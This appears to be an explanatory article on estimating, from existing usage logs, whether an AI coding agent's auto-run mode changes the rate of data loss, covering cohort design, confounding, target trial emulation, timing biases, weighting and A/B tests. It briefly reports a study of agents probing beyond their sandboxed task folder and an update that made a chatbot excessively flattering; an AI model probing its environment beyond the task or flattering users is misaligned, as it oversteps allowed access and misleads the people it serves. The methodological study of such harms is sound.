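# Estimating how a deployment feature changes harm from existing AI usage logs

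## What a retrospective cohort analysis of usage logs is

A retrospective cohort analysis of usage logs uses existing records to estimate whether a feature of an AI system changed how often use of the system led to harm. The feature can be any setting of a released system that could have been different, such as permission for an agent to act without asking, a voice mode or a newer model version. The usage log records each session's time, settings, messages and actions. Companies release such features to some users before others, or to everyone at once. When they later want to know whether a feature raised or lowered harm, they often have only the log, because nobody ran an experiment.

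The analyst must define the cohort, exposure, outcome and follow-up before counting anything. The cohort is the set of sessions or users under study, and the rule for including them must not depend on what happened later. Exposure means having the feature, so the cohort divides into exposed and unexposed groups. The outcome is the harm, defined precisely enough that two reviewers reading the same session would agree on whether it occurred. Follow-up is the period after exposure during which a harm counts.

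A hypothetical company's coding agent has two modes. Ask-first mode requires the user's approval before the agent runs a command on the user's computer, and auto-run mode does not. The cohort is 100,000 sessions from one month, half in each mode. The outcome is the loss of data the user wanted to keep, and follow-up lasts seven days. The company finds 200 losses after auto-run sessions (4 per 1,000 sessions) and 250 after ask-first sessions (5 per 1,000).

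Researchers usually compare such rates with a risk ratio or a risk difference. The risk ratio is the harm rate with the feature divided by the rate without it, here 0.8. The risk difference is the first rate minus the second, here −1 per 1,000. The two measures can leave very different impressions of the same effect. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), gives an example in which 3 people in a million fall ill with a treatment and 1 in a million without it. The ratio of 3 sounds alarming, but the difference of 2 in a million does not. Still, for a product with a billion sessions a year, a difference of 2 in a million would mean 2,000 extra harms a year.

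Both measures need a denominator. Reports of the 450 losses, without a count of the sessions that went well, would be useless for comparing the modes. Jiang and Colditz (2026) point out in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that AI incident reports in general yield neither rates nor valid comparisons without a defined population at risk.

### Neighbouring designs

In an analysis of usage logs, "retrospective" means that the sessions ended before anyone thought of comparing them. The reasoning still runs forward from exposure to outcome, even though the investigator collects the data afterward, as *Cohort studies*, by Grimes and Schulz, explains. Some writers reserve the word for case-control studies, while others use it when the data existed before the idea for the study. Because of this confusion, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting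 guideline for medical research, advises authors not to rely on the word alone.

In a prospective cohort study, the investigators define their groups and measurements before the outcomes occur. Jiang and Colditz ran one on AI agents. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine models, gave each the same 18 tasks in a sandbox, and defined beforehand what would count as "curiosity" (opening a file in the task folder that the task did not need) and "probing" (going beyond that folder, for instance by searching the system). They did not control whether an agent was curious. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when an agent had been curious earlier in the same task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far into it the agent was. Jiang and Colditz rightly interpret this association as causal only under further assumptions. Planning ahead gave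 them clean measurements in the right time order, but it could not make curious and incurious agents alike in every other respect.

In a randomised experiment, the company would assign sessions to modes at random, so the two groups would differ at the start only by chance.

A case-control study starts from the outcome. The investigator collects cases of harm, picks some harmless sessions as controls, and looks back to see how often each group had the feature. Because the investigator sets the number of controls, the study alone can't show how common harm is. The design saves work when harm is rare and exposure is laborious to establish, and it can be done within a cohort. *Cohort studies* (Doll, 2001), a history of the method, describes a study of magnetic fields and cancer among 223,000 electricity workers in which the researchers reconstructed detailed exposures for only about 11,000 men.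 A company with long agent transcripts could likewise read every session that ended in harm and a random sample of the rest.

The retrospective cohort study came out of medicine, where it suited hazards that had already caused harm by the time anyone studied them. Doll's earliest example is Frost's 1933 study of tuberculosis in a small Tennessee town, which used interviews to reconstruct who had lived with whom and when. People with a family contact developed the disease at a rate of 12.9 per 1,000 a year, compared with 6.8 for those without. Bradford Hill then used company records to study about 1,000 nickel refinery workers and pensioners, and found 16 deaths from lung cancer where one was expected from national rates. The industry had requested the study for its own information, and Hill did not describe it publicly until 1966. Doll's study of gas workers, published in 1952, was the first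 published occupational study of this kind.

### What would have happened otherwise

Usage logs alone cannot establish that auto-run is the safer mode, even if its risk ratio is 0.8, because they cannot record what would have happened in the same sessions under the other mode.

Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. For each session, Y(1) is the outcome if the session has the feature and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, with 1 for harm and 0 for none. The effect on that session is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single session, and analysts estimate averages instead. The average effect over the whole cohort is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean. The average effect on the exposed is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], the mean over only the sessions that had the feature (A = 1). *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*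 (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to AI systems generally, with X for the recorded context, A for the system's setting and Y for the result.

We can fill in the missing outcomes in an invented example. Suppose users work on two kinds of project, throwaway experiments and live systems, and use auto-run mostly for the experiments.

| Project | Mode | Sessions | Losses | Losses per 1,000 |
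|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway | Auto-run | 40,000 | 80 | 2 |
| Throwaway | Ask-first | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Live | Auto-run | 10,000 | 120 | 12 |
| Live | Ask-first | 40,000 | 240 | 6 |

Suppose too that nothing else separates the groups. Auto-run then doubles the risk on both kinds of project, and the overall ratio is 0.8 only because users switched it on more often where there was little to lose. If the AI had asked first in the 50,000 auto-run sessions, there would have been 100 losses instead of 200, so the average effect on the exposed is 2 extra losses per 1,000 sessions. If all 100,000 sessions had used auto-run, there would have been 700 losses, compared with 350 if the AI had asked first in all of them. The average effect over everyone is therefore 3.5 extra losses per 1,000 sessions.

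Both averages are correct. The effect on the exposed is the harm auto-run did to the people who used it, while the effect over everyone is what the company should look at before making auto-run compulsory. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of whether users leave a chatbot after it refuses a request, estimates the effect on the exposed, which here is the effect of refusal in conversations where the model did refuse, rather than an average over all prompts.

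### When a difference is an effect

Four conditions have to hold before an analyst can read a comparison from logs as an effect.

The log must record every confounder, meaning anything that affects both who has the feature and how often harm occurs. More exactly, among sessions with the same recorded characteristics, the exposed ones would have had the same average harm rate as the unexposed if they too had gone without the feature. Hernán and Robins use heart transplants to show how this condition can fail. If doctors give scarce hearts to the sickest patients, the recipients would have died at a higher rate than other patients even without the operation. In the coding example, the confounder is the kind of project. If the log doesn't record it, the analyst can't compare sessions from the same kind of project and is left with the wrong estimate of 0.8. Ten times as many sessions would only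 narrow the interval around that estimate. Hernán and Robins stress that the condition can't be tested, because a test would need Y(0) for the exposed sessions.

Overlap means that every kind of session in the comparison had some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being exposed. If the company's bank customers can never switch on auto-run, the log contains no evidence about auto-run at banks. Unlike confounding, a lack of overlap can be found by counting the exposed and unexposed sessions of each kind, though the counts shrink as the kinds are defined more narrowly. Kireyev left Llama-2-13b-chat out of the main results because it had refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answered prompts for comparison.

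The feature must also be well defined. Hernán and Robins point out that "a heart transplant" has no single effect if surgeons differ in skill. Likewise, "auto-run" has no single effect if one release let the agent delete files and the next did not. Kireyev concedes that treating refusals as one thing groups replies that differ in wording and length.

Finally, one user's exposure must not affect another's outcome. If an auto-run agent damages a shared repository, the loss may surface in a colleague's ask-first session, and the analyst will then count it against the wrong mode. Repeated sessions by one person raise a similar problem. Kireyev widens the error margins to account for users who appear many times, but notes that this correction does not remove the influence of one conversation on the next.

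Random assignment addresses confounding and lack of overlap, but it doesn't by itself solve the problems caused by a vaguely defined feature or a shared repository. An experiment on auto-run would have to address those too, perhaps by assigning whole teams to a mode.

### What a log holds and lacks

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the fullest list of records an investigator would want. Their paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, presents a framework for finding the causes of harm involving agents. They ask developers to keep complete activity logs: system prompts, user prompts, outside material such as web pages, and the model's reasoning traces, responses and actions, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers. They also want the exact model and system version, runtime settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), and a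 change log covering both the model and the software around it. For tools, they want the version, the actions the agent attempted, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after.

Real logs fall short of this in different ways. Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat includes the exact model version and sampling settings for each message. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or temperature settings, although users could change the temperature with a slider.

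Ezell and colleagues had single incidents in mind. A cohort analysis needs the same fields for sessions in which nothing went wrong, but those records may already have been deleted under retention rules. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. This is sensible for privacy, but an analyst who arrived a year later would find many of the flagged sessions and few of the ordinary ones, and so would lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm. Sessions from customers with zero-retention agreements would be missing altogether.

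Logs also lack information for reasons unrelated to storage. Ezell and colleagues note that the prompt may not make the user's intention clear, and that only the user may know which permissions and accounts the agent received. Logs usually omit the stakes too. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder is scrap or the only copy of a thesis. Purpose and stakes often influence which mode people choose, so their absence threatens the condition on confounders. Logs can also miss later consequences, which makes the outcome data incomplete. If a user discovers the loss two months later, the session stays in the log as harmless, and such missed harms may not be equally common in both groups.

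### Three kinds of feature

How much these gaps matter depends on how sessions came to have the feature.

Users choose whether to use some features, such as auto-run, and their reasons may also be related to harm. Software can make choices on similar grounds. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that picks which model answers each query. If it sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs because its queries were harder.

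Other features change on a particular date. Ezell and colleagues discuss OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, which made the model excessively flattering. When an update reaches everybody at once, users' preferences can't explain who has it. The analysis then compares logs from before and after the update, and anything else that changed around that date could also explain a difference. Hill's nickel refinery similarly changed its processes in 1923, and no man who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. Hill thought it was easy to infer that the change had removed the hazard. He was probably right, because the earlier excess of cancers was so large, although the later recruits had also had fewer years in which to fall ill.

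A few features vary by chance from one response to the next. Language models usually choose their words at random from a range of likely ones, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and grant a nearly identical request in another. Kireyev treats this variation as a naturally occurring randomized experiment. This works only if the prompts are alike in everything that affects both the refusal and what the user does next, and it covers only features that the random draw can change. It doesn't cover auto-run, because the draw doesn't determine whether a user has switched it on.

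A feature can also change from one kind to another over time. Auto-run, for example, might start as an optional preview and become the default for everyone in March. The log would then contain both people who chose the feature and people who had it switched on for them. An analyst who pooled the two groups would have to account for why some users chose the feature and for other differences between the periods before and after March.

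## The case for adjusting existing logs

Users who choose auto-run differ from users who don't, but an analyst can correct for any difference that the log records. Supporters of adjustment therefore think analysts can often use existing logs to estimate a feature's effect on the rate of harm, even when users chose it themselves. Most of their methods come from epidemiology, where researchers have long used them on medical records and insurance claims.

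### Why use logs when experiments are possible

Frauen and colleagues make the general argument for AI systems, whose developers constantly need to know what would happen if they changed one component, such as a prompt template or the rule that routes queries to models. They advise developers to ask first whether a long enough log could reveal the effect under openly stated assumptions. They call this identifiability and distinguish it from estimation, which is calculating the effect from limited data. For example, if an AI judge that favours long answers scores everything in the log, and no person has graded any of the same answers, the effect on users is not identifiable.

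The main advantage of logs is their size. Suppose data loss follows 9.2 of every 10,000 auto-run sessions and 4.6 of every 10,000 ask-first sessions. A test with 1,000 sessions in each mode would produce one or two losses altogether, far too few to tell the modes apart. The company would need about 51,000 sessions in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need about 510,000.

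A large company could run an experiment of that size, but with 51,000 sessions in each mode, the auto-run group would suffer about 23 losses that asking first would have prevented. The sessions in a log have already taken place, so analysing them adds no losses. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, would prefer a randomised trial, but write that researchers resort to existing data when one is not "feasible, ethical, and timely".

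A new experiment may not answer a question about the past. If a company withdrew a permission last spring and now wants to know how many losses the permission caused, an experiment this winter would test a different model on different users. Experiments can also miss the people most at risk. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, note that medical trials often exclude children and older patients with several illnesses, who are vulnerable to side effects, and that consent procedures narrow the group further. Similarly, a trial of auto-run among volunteers would reveal little about novices who switch it on without reading the warning, but the log includes them.

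Harms that build up slowly are harder still to catch in an experiment. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people read arguments written by AI, or write with a biased model, and researchers measure the result soon afterwards. The paper compares this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. These experiments can explain a mechanism, but they can't show what years of heavy chatbot use do to depression, or whether people who rely on AI for health advice stop seeing doctors. By the time a rigorous study appears, newer models have usually overtaken the one it tested. Parikh and colleagues want researchers to follow cohorts for long periods, imitate trials with existing data, and study what happens when a policy or model version changes.

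This is a better argument for long records than for company logs. Parikh and colleagues themselves object that platform data cover only active users, which they liken to studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes. The objection is serious for a study of whether using a chatbot at all causes depression, since people who never use one leave no log. It matters less for auto-run, because both groups use the product and appear in the same log. Company logs also don't usually contain diagnoses. The study Parikh and colleagues sketch of chatbots and depression in 13- to 17-year-olds combines a year of app-usage logs and self-reports with a depression questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis.

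### Designing the experiment that nobody ran

Hernán and Robins recommend that analysts begin by writing down the randomised experiment that would answer their question, which they call the target trial. The analysts then imitate each part of it as closely as the records allow. If the imitation succeeds, the records give the same answer as the trial would have given, apart from chance. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with hormone therapy and breast cancer. For auto-run, the protocol might look like this:

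| Part | Target trial | Imitation in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Users who can choose either mode and have not used auto-run for 30 days | The same, from account settings and the previous 30 days of records |
| Strategies | Auto-run throughout the session, or ask-first throughout | The mode in force when the session opens |
| Assignment | By lot, as the session opens | Adjustment for recorded differences, such as the stakes |
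| Follow-up | From the session's opening (time zero) until seven days after it ends | The same |
| Outcome | Permanent loss of wanted data through a command in that session | The same, with human reviewers checking a sample |
| Contrast | Risk ratio and risk difference between assigned modes | The same measures, between opening modes |
| Analysis | Direct comparison of the two rates | Comparison after standardising or weighting |

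The log may lack the information that an eligibility rule requires. Hernán and Robins describe a billing database that shows whether a woman had a mammogram but not the findings, so researchers can't exclude women with suspicious results and must settle for a somewhat different trial. A company would have the same problem if its log didn't show which customers' administrators had locked the auto-run setting.

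The 30-day rule makes this a trial of starting auto-run. Users who have had it on for a year belong in another trial that assigns them to keep it or turn it off. Imitating both trials provides a useful check, because if losses seem to fall both when people turn auto-run on and when they turn it off, at least one of the comparisons is probably unfair.

The strategies also need precise definitions. Goetghebeur and colleagues point out that a "breastfeeding intervention" could mean that mothers are offered a support programme, attend it, start to breastfeed, or continue for three months. A health authority can only make the offer, so it needs to know the effect of offering. Similarly, a company can offer auto-run, but users decide whether to switch it on. The company can't predict what would happen if it removed the option by comparing users who switched it on with those who didn't, unless it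 also knows how many people would have used it and for what.

Outcomes need checking because nobody designed the log for research. Hernán and Robins warn that a "breast cancer" code in an insurance database may mean that a doctor diagnosed cancer, or only suspected it and ordered a test. Similarly, an entry for a deleted folder could record an accident or a cleanup the user asked for.

Some users will change mode during a session. The simplest analysis counts each session under the mode it started in. This comes closest to what trial researchers call an intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by the treatment they were assigned. The company may instead want the per-protocol effect, which is the effect of keeping to one mode throughout. To estimate this, the analyst stops following a session when its user changes mode and gives more weight to similar sessions that stay in the same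 mode. Without the weights, the estimate could be badly wrong, because users may turn auto-run off just as the work becomes dangerous.

Medical researchers now have a 21-item checklist, TARGET, for reporting studies of this kind. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* explains that they must specify every part of the trial they are emulating and show how they matched it to their data. A company could publish the same details without releasing any conversations.

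### Errors of timing

In a randomised trial, people become eligible, receive their assignment and enter follow-up at about the same time. An analyst working from a log has to choose these times afterwards. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* that a poor choice can produce a false result even when the data include every confounder.

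Suppose 10,000 users have access to auto-run for four weeks, and auto-run has no effect on safety. In each two-week period, 2% of users lose data. After the first period, the 200 users who lost data are too nervous to try auto-run, and half of the other 9,800 switch it on. In the second period, 98 of the 4,900 users with auto-run lose data, as do 98 of the 4,900 who had lost nothing but left it off. An analyst who compares users who ever used auto-run with those who never did will find that 98 of 4,900 (2%) lost data in the first group and 298 of 5,100 (5.8%) in the second, so auto-run will appear to cut the risk by about two-thirds.

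It is a mistake to credit auto-run with the two loss-free weeks before anyone switched it on. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time, because in the original examples patients had to survive long enough to receive the treatment. If the analyst starts counting losses for both groups on the day of the switch, and excludes users who had already lost data, 98 of 4,900 users in each group lose data. A dashboard that divides customers into "has used auto-run" and "has never used auto-run" contains this error.

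Studying only the users who kept auto-run on creates a different problem. People who lose data in the first week will often turn it off. Those who still have it on three months later are disproportionately people who are careful, lucky or have little to lose, so their good record is weak evidence about what happens to someone who turns it on today. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe how this problem misled doctors about hormone therapy. An observational study compared women already on the therapy with women who weren't, and found less heart disease among those taking it. A randomised trial later found more heart disease among women given the therapy. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who had just started the therapy with women who hadn't, and also found an increase.

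Timing errors can greatly distort an estimate. In one analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that Hansford and colleagues discuss, a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio (a ratio of the rates at which events occur over time) of 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. With the timing corrected, the ratio was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28). In an earlier study of statins, people who had taken the drugs for more than four years had 0.23 times the odds of lung cancer. Another team's redesigned analysis, which compared people starting statins with people not starting them, found a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer.

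Such errors are also common in published work, so an analyst who has avoided them has already done better than most. Hansford and colleagues report that over 75% of 200 sampled observational drug studies had at least one avoidable error from misaligned timing. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives 70%, apparently for the same sample.

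Choosing the right starting point doesn't always settle which group a person belongs to. Suppose the company wants to compare new customers who switch auto-run on within a week with those who never do. A customer who loses data on the second day, still in ask-first mode, fits both strategies. Hernán and colleagues suggest entering the customer twice, with one copy under each strategy, so that the early loss counts against both. The analyst removes a copy once the customer's behaviour no longer fits its strategy, and reweights the remaining copies to make up for those removed. When researchers studying chemotherapy for colon cancer sorted patients by how long their treatment had lasted, shorter courses had a hazard ratio of 3.33 for worse survival. With copies, the ratio was 0.96, which matched a randomised trial.

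### Adjusting for the stakes

Even with correct timing, sessions in the two modes differ because users chose the mode. Suppose the company finishes imitating the trial and has 200,000 sessions, half in each mode. Before each session, it recorded whether the stakes were low, as with a backed-up experiment, or high, as with a live system. The figures are invented, the log is larger than the one used earlier, and losses are rarer because only permanent ones count.

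| Stakes | Mode | Sessions | Losses | Losses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Auto-run | 90,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Low | Ask-first | 30,000 | 3 | 1 |
| High | Auto-run | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| High | Ask-first | 70,000 | 70 | 10 |
| All | Auto-run | 100,000 | 38 | 3.8 |
| All | Ask-first | 100,000 | 73 | 7.3 |

The crude risk ratio is 3.8 divided by 7.3, or 0.52. This is sound as a forecast, because someone who knows only that a session is in ask-first mode should expect nearly twice the risk of loss.

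*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes software to forecast which of an AI system's recommendations to professionals are likely to fail. The software would rate recommendations by the stakes of the case, their accuracy and their fit with institutional guidelines. After thousands of cases, it could warn a doctor that experts had usually overruled similar advice. In a feasibility study of three eye cases, one ophthalmologist agreed with eight of the nine ratings. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that testing the predictions would take at least 500 cases. Even excellent predictions would not estimate what any feature of the system contributed to the failures. So the company can't infer from a good forecast that moving its ask-first users to auto-run would halve their losses.

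Within each level of stakes, in fact, auto-run doubles the risk. To combine the two levels, the analyst can use standardisation, which gives both modes the same mix of sessions:

Standardised rate for mode a = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | A = a, X = x]

Here X is the stakes, A is the mode and Y is the loss. The formula multiplies a mode's loss rate at each level of stakes by that level's share of all sessions, then adds the results. Of the 200,000 sessions, 60% are low-stakes and 40% are high-stakes. The rate for auto-run is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 losses per 10,000 sessions, and the rate for ask-first is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. The risk ratio is 2 and the risk difference is 4.6 per 10,000. If the stakes were the only confounder, the company should expect 184 losses with every session in auto-run and 92 with every session in ask-first.

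To estimate the effect on the exposed, the analyst instead uses the mix of sessions that had auto-run, which has nine low-stakes sessions for every high-stakes one. The rates are then 3.8 with auto-run and 1.9 without, so the ratio is still 2 but the difference is smaller.

A real log has too many characteristics for a simple table, so the analyst fits one statistical model to the auto-run sessions and another to the ask-first sessions, uses both to predict the risk for every session, and averages the difference. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) shows that the result is generally biased if these models are wrong. Errors in the auto-run model matter most for kinds of session where auto-run is rare, because the model has to predict the most missing outcomes there. In the example, the 10,000 high-stakes auto-run sessions are used to estimate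 the auto-run risk for another 70,000 sessions. Their 20 losses supply 8 of the 9.2 points in the standardised rate, so even with 200,000 sessions in the log, chance alone leaves a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of roughly 1.3 to 3.2.

#### Weighting by the propensity score

Another method models who chose the feature instead of modelling the harm. The propensity score, π(X), is the probability that a session with characteristics X was in auto-run mode. It is 90,000 / 120,000 = 0.75 for low-stakes sessions and 10,000 / 80,000 = 0.125 for high-stakes ones. Each session then counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the mode it had:

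Estimated effect = (1/N) Σ [A·Y / π(X) − (1 − A)·Y / (1 − π(X))]

N is the number of sessions, here 200,000. A high-stakes auto-run session counts as 1 / 0.125 = 8 sessions, and a low-stakes one counts as 1⅓. The weighted auto-run losses are therefore 18 × 1⅓ + 20 × 8 = 184, and weighting the ask-first losses the same way gives 92. Dividing by N gives the same rates as before, 9.2 and 4.6 per 10,000 sessions. The two methods give identical results here because the example has only two kinds of session. With more complicated models, they will usually differ.

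Weighting requires a correct model of who uses the feature, and it becomes unstable when some propensity scores approach 0 or 1. If only one in 100 high-stakes sessions used auto-run, each one that did would count as 100 sessions, and a single extra loss among them could noticeably change the result. Analysts often limit the scores to a range such as 0.05 to 0.95, so that no session counts more than 20 times. Zhang and colleagues explain that this makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A company with millions of sessions benefits less from the added steadiness, while the bias doesn't shrink as the log grows.

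#### Combining the two models

The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), uses both kinds of model. With μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) for the predicted risks in auto-run and ask-first mode, it is:

Estimated effect = (1/N) Σ [μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + A·(Y − μ₁(X)) / π(X) − (1 − A)·(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − π(X))]

The first two terms are the standardised estimate. The rest corrects it using the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, weighted by the propensity score. If either the outcome models or the propensity model is right, the estimate is right on average in a large sample, provided the other conditions hold.

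In the example, suppose the outcome models ignore the stakes, and so predict 3.8 losses per 10,000 for every session in auto-run and 7.3 for every session in ask-first, but the propensity scores are correct. The auto-run model's predictions are much too low for high-stakes sessions, each of which counts eight times, so the weighted errors average +5.4 per 10,000. For ask-first they average −2.7. Adding these corrections to the predictions restores the rates of 9.2 and 4.6. Suppose instead that the outcome models are right but the analyst wrongly gives every session a propensity score of 0.5. The prediction errors average zero at each level of stakes, so the wrong weights introduce no bias.

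If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimator returns the crude rates of 3.8 and 7.3, and auto-run looks safer again. Zhang and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, and they quote a warning that the method may be "doubly fragile" when both models are wrong. In their simulations, doubly robust methods generally gave better protection than a single model, and a variant that uses the propensity weights to fit the outcome models did particularly well. All of these simulations assumed that the researchers had measured every confounder.

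For AI logs, X may include the whole conversation, the retrieved documents and the user's history. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning for such data. In this method, flexible models predict the outcome and the use of the feature from X, and the analyst then estimates the effect from the variation those predictions leave unexplained. A language model could read the opening request and the project's files and estimate the stakes. It would have to use only material that existed before the agent's first command, because the mode could have influenced everything after that.

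Adjustment is harder when the feature can change from step to step. An agent might ask before some commands and not others, and an early command may make later ones more dangerous. The current stakes then both affect whether the agent asks and result from earlier choices. Ordinary adjustment can't handle this, so Hernán and Robins recommend techniques called g-methods. Frauen and colleagues consider evaluating such long sequences of agent actions an open research problem, especially when the log contains few examples of the alternative.

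### Assumptions behind the adjusted estimate

The adjusted ratio of 2 is only as accurate as the record of the stakes. Even smoking, among the most familiar confounders in medical research, can be recorded poorly. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) reports that in one New York hospital's records, 36.4% of the entries on smoking status were "unknown", and 54.5% of patients had implausible changes, such as from current smoker to someone who had never smoked.

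Labelling errors can undo the adjustment. Suppose software guesses the stakes from file names and mislabels 10% of high-stakes sessions and 10% of low-stakes sessions, regardless of mode or outcome. Low-stakes work is so common in auto-run that half of the auto-run sessions labelled high-stakes would actually be low-stakes. Standardising by these labels gives 5.9 losses per 10,000 for auto-run and 5.7 for ask-first, a ratio of 1.04, so the doubling of risk almost disappears. With 20% mislabelled, the ratio is 0.73. The company can at least detect this problem by having people relabel a sample of sessions.

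The feature must be well defined, which is hard when an AI system adapts to each user. Parikh and colleagues point out that people with nominally the same exposure then receive different treatments. An average over those treatments can still be useful, but it may not hold for a different group of customers.

The most important assumption behind the adjusted estimate is that the stakes are the only confounder. Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether adjusting for prompts and logged context is enough even for routing, where software makes the choice. A person chooses whether to use auto-run, possibly for reasons the log doesn't record. Vart argues that "emulation" overstates what the analysis can do, since it can't balance factors nobody recorded, and would prefer "approximation". That seems a fair description of the result, but writing the protocol first is still useful.

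Analysts can look for signs that the assumption has failed by comparing the groups on a negative control, an outcome that the feature cannot affect. Hernán and Robins suggest brain cancer or pneumonia for their study of hormone therapy. For auto-run, the company could count data lost through disk failures. If these losses were more common among ask-first users with the same recorded stakes, the groups would probably differ in something else, such as how often they make backups. Equal rates would suggest that the groups have similar backup habits, but the groups could still differ in how clearly they write instructions, which doesn't affect losses from disk failures but could easily affect what an agent deletes.

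## The case for assigning the feature in advance

Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Specialists in online experiments therefore want the company to assign a feature to users at random, before anyone uses it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run tens of thousands of these experiments a year, often called A/B tests. It recommends cohort studies and other observational methods only where an experiment isn't possible.

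Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who experienced more crashes and error messages were less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more of them and are also less likely to leave. An analyst could adjust for hours of use, but the need is obvious here only because it would be absurd to conclude that crashes make customers loyal. If users of a new backup tool had been less likely to cancel, the result would have looked like good news, and perhaps nobody would have checked whether heavy use explained it.

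### Why chance balances the groups

Suppose the company draws lots as each session opens to decide between auto-run and ask-first mode. The draw takes no account of the stakes, the user's skill or anything else about the session. It is therefore independent of both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and each group is a random sample of all the sessions. It follows that, apart from chance:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

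The left side is the difference between two loss rates that the company can count. The right side is the average effect over everyone.

In the log of 200,000 sessions, users chose the mode themselves, and high-stakes work made up 10% of auto-run sessions and 70% of ask-first sessions. Random assignment would put the share at about 40% in each group. With 100,000 sessions per group, the two shares would typically differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. The unadjusted loss rates would be about 9.2 and 4.6 per 10,000, even if nobody had recorded the stakes. Random assignment would also balance how clearly users write their instructions, and the check on disk failures could not detect differences in that. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, points out that randomisation deals even with confounders the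 researcher isn't aware of.

Some imbalance remains by chance, but the confidence interval allows for it and, unlike confounding, it shrinks as the experiment grows.

The feature has to be assigned truly at random. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) defines a randomised experiment as one in which the researcher controls the assignment and no characteristic of the participants, observed or unobserved, affects it. Kohavi and colleagues recount that a US Veterans Administration trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis failed because doctors influenced the selection of patients. An account manager who exempted nervous customers from auto-run would undermine the experiment in the same way.

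Users can also go missing from the data after being properly randomized. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, give the example of an experiment that should have had equal groups but ended with 821,588 users in one and 815,482 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million experiments. Their systems would mark the result as invalid, since the missing users might, for instance, be those whose software crashed before it logged anything.

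### What planning adds on its own

A company can gain a lot from planning ahead even if it lets users choose their mode. It can define a permanent loss before it sees any results, so nobody can pick the definition that makes auto-run look best. It can ask users at the start of a session whether they have a backup and what they would lose without one, recording a confounder that the log would otherwise lack. Two months later, it can contact everyone in the study, including people who have stopped using the product, to learn about losses they discovered late.

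Planning also lets researchers study outcomes that no log contains. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the company and the MIT Media Lab compared users' conversations with their survey answers, including whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The two organisations also measured loneliness in a separate four-week randomised trial. They caution that such self-reports may not capture what people really feel.

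None of this makes the two groups alike, as in Jiang and Colditz's study of curious agents. Accurate answers about backups would let the company adjust for backups, but it could adjust for clear instructions only if it had also measured those. Only random assignment can remove the confounding itself, even when the company takes the outcomes from an ordinary log.

### How many sessions an experiment needs

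For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of sessions in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the loss rates with and without auto-run. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if auto-run had no effect, the test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80%. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes 80% as a common choice.

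With rates of 0.00092 and 0.00046, the numerator is about 7.85 × 0.00138 and the denominator is 0.00046², which gives the 51,000 sessions mentioned earlier. The company should expect about 47 losses in the auto-run group and 23 in the other. If both rates were ten times lower, the numerator would fall tenfold and the denominator a hundredfold, so n would rise tenfold. The expected number of losses would stay the same, because power depends mainly on how many losses occur. Smaller effects are harder to detect, so if auto-run raised the rate by half, from 4.6 to 6.9 per 10,000, the experiment would need about 170,000 sessions per group.

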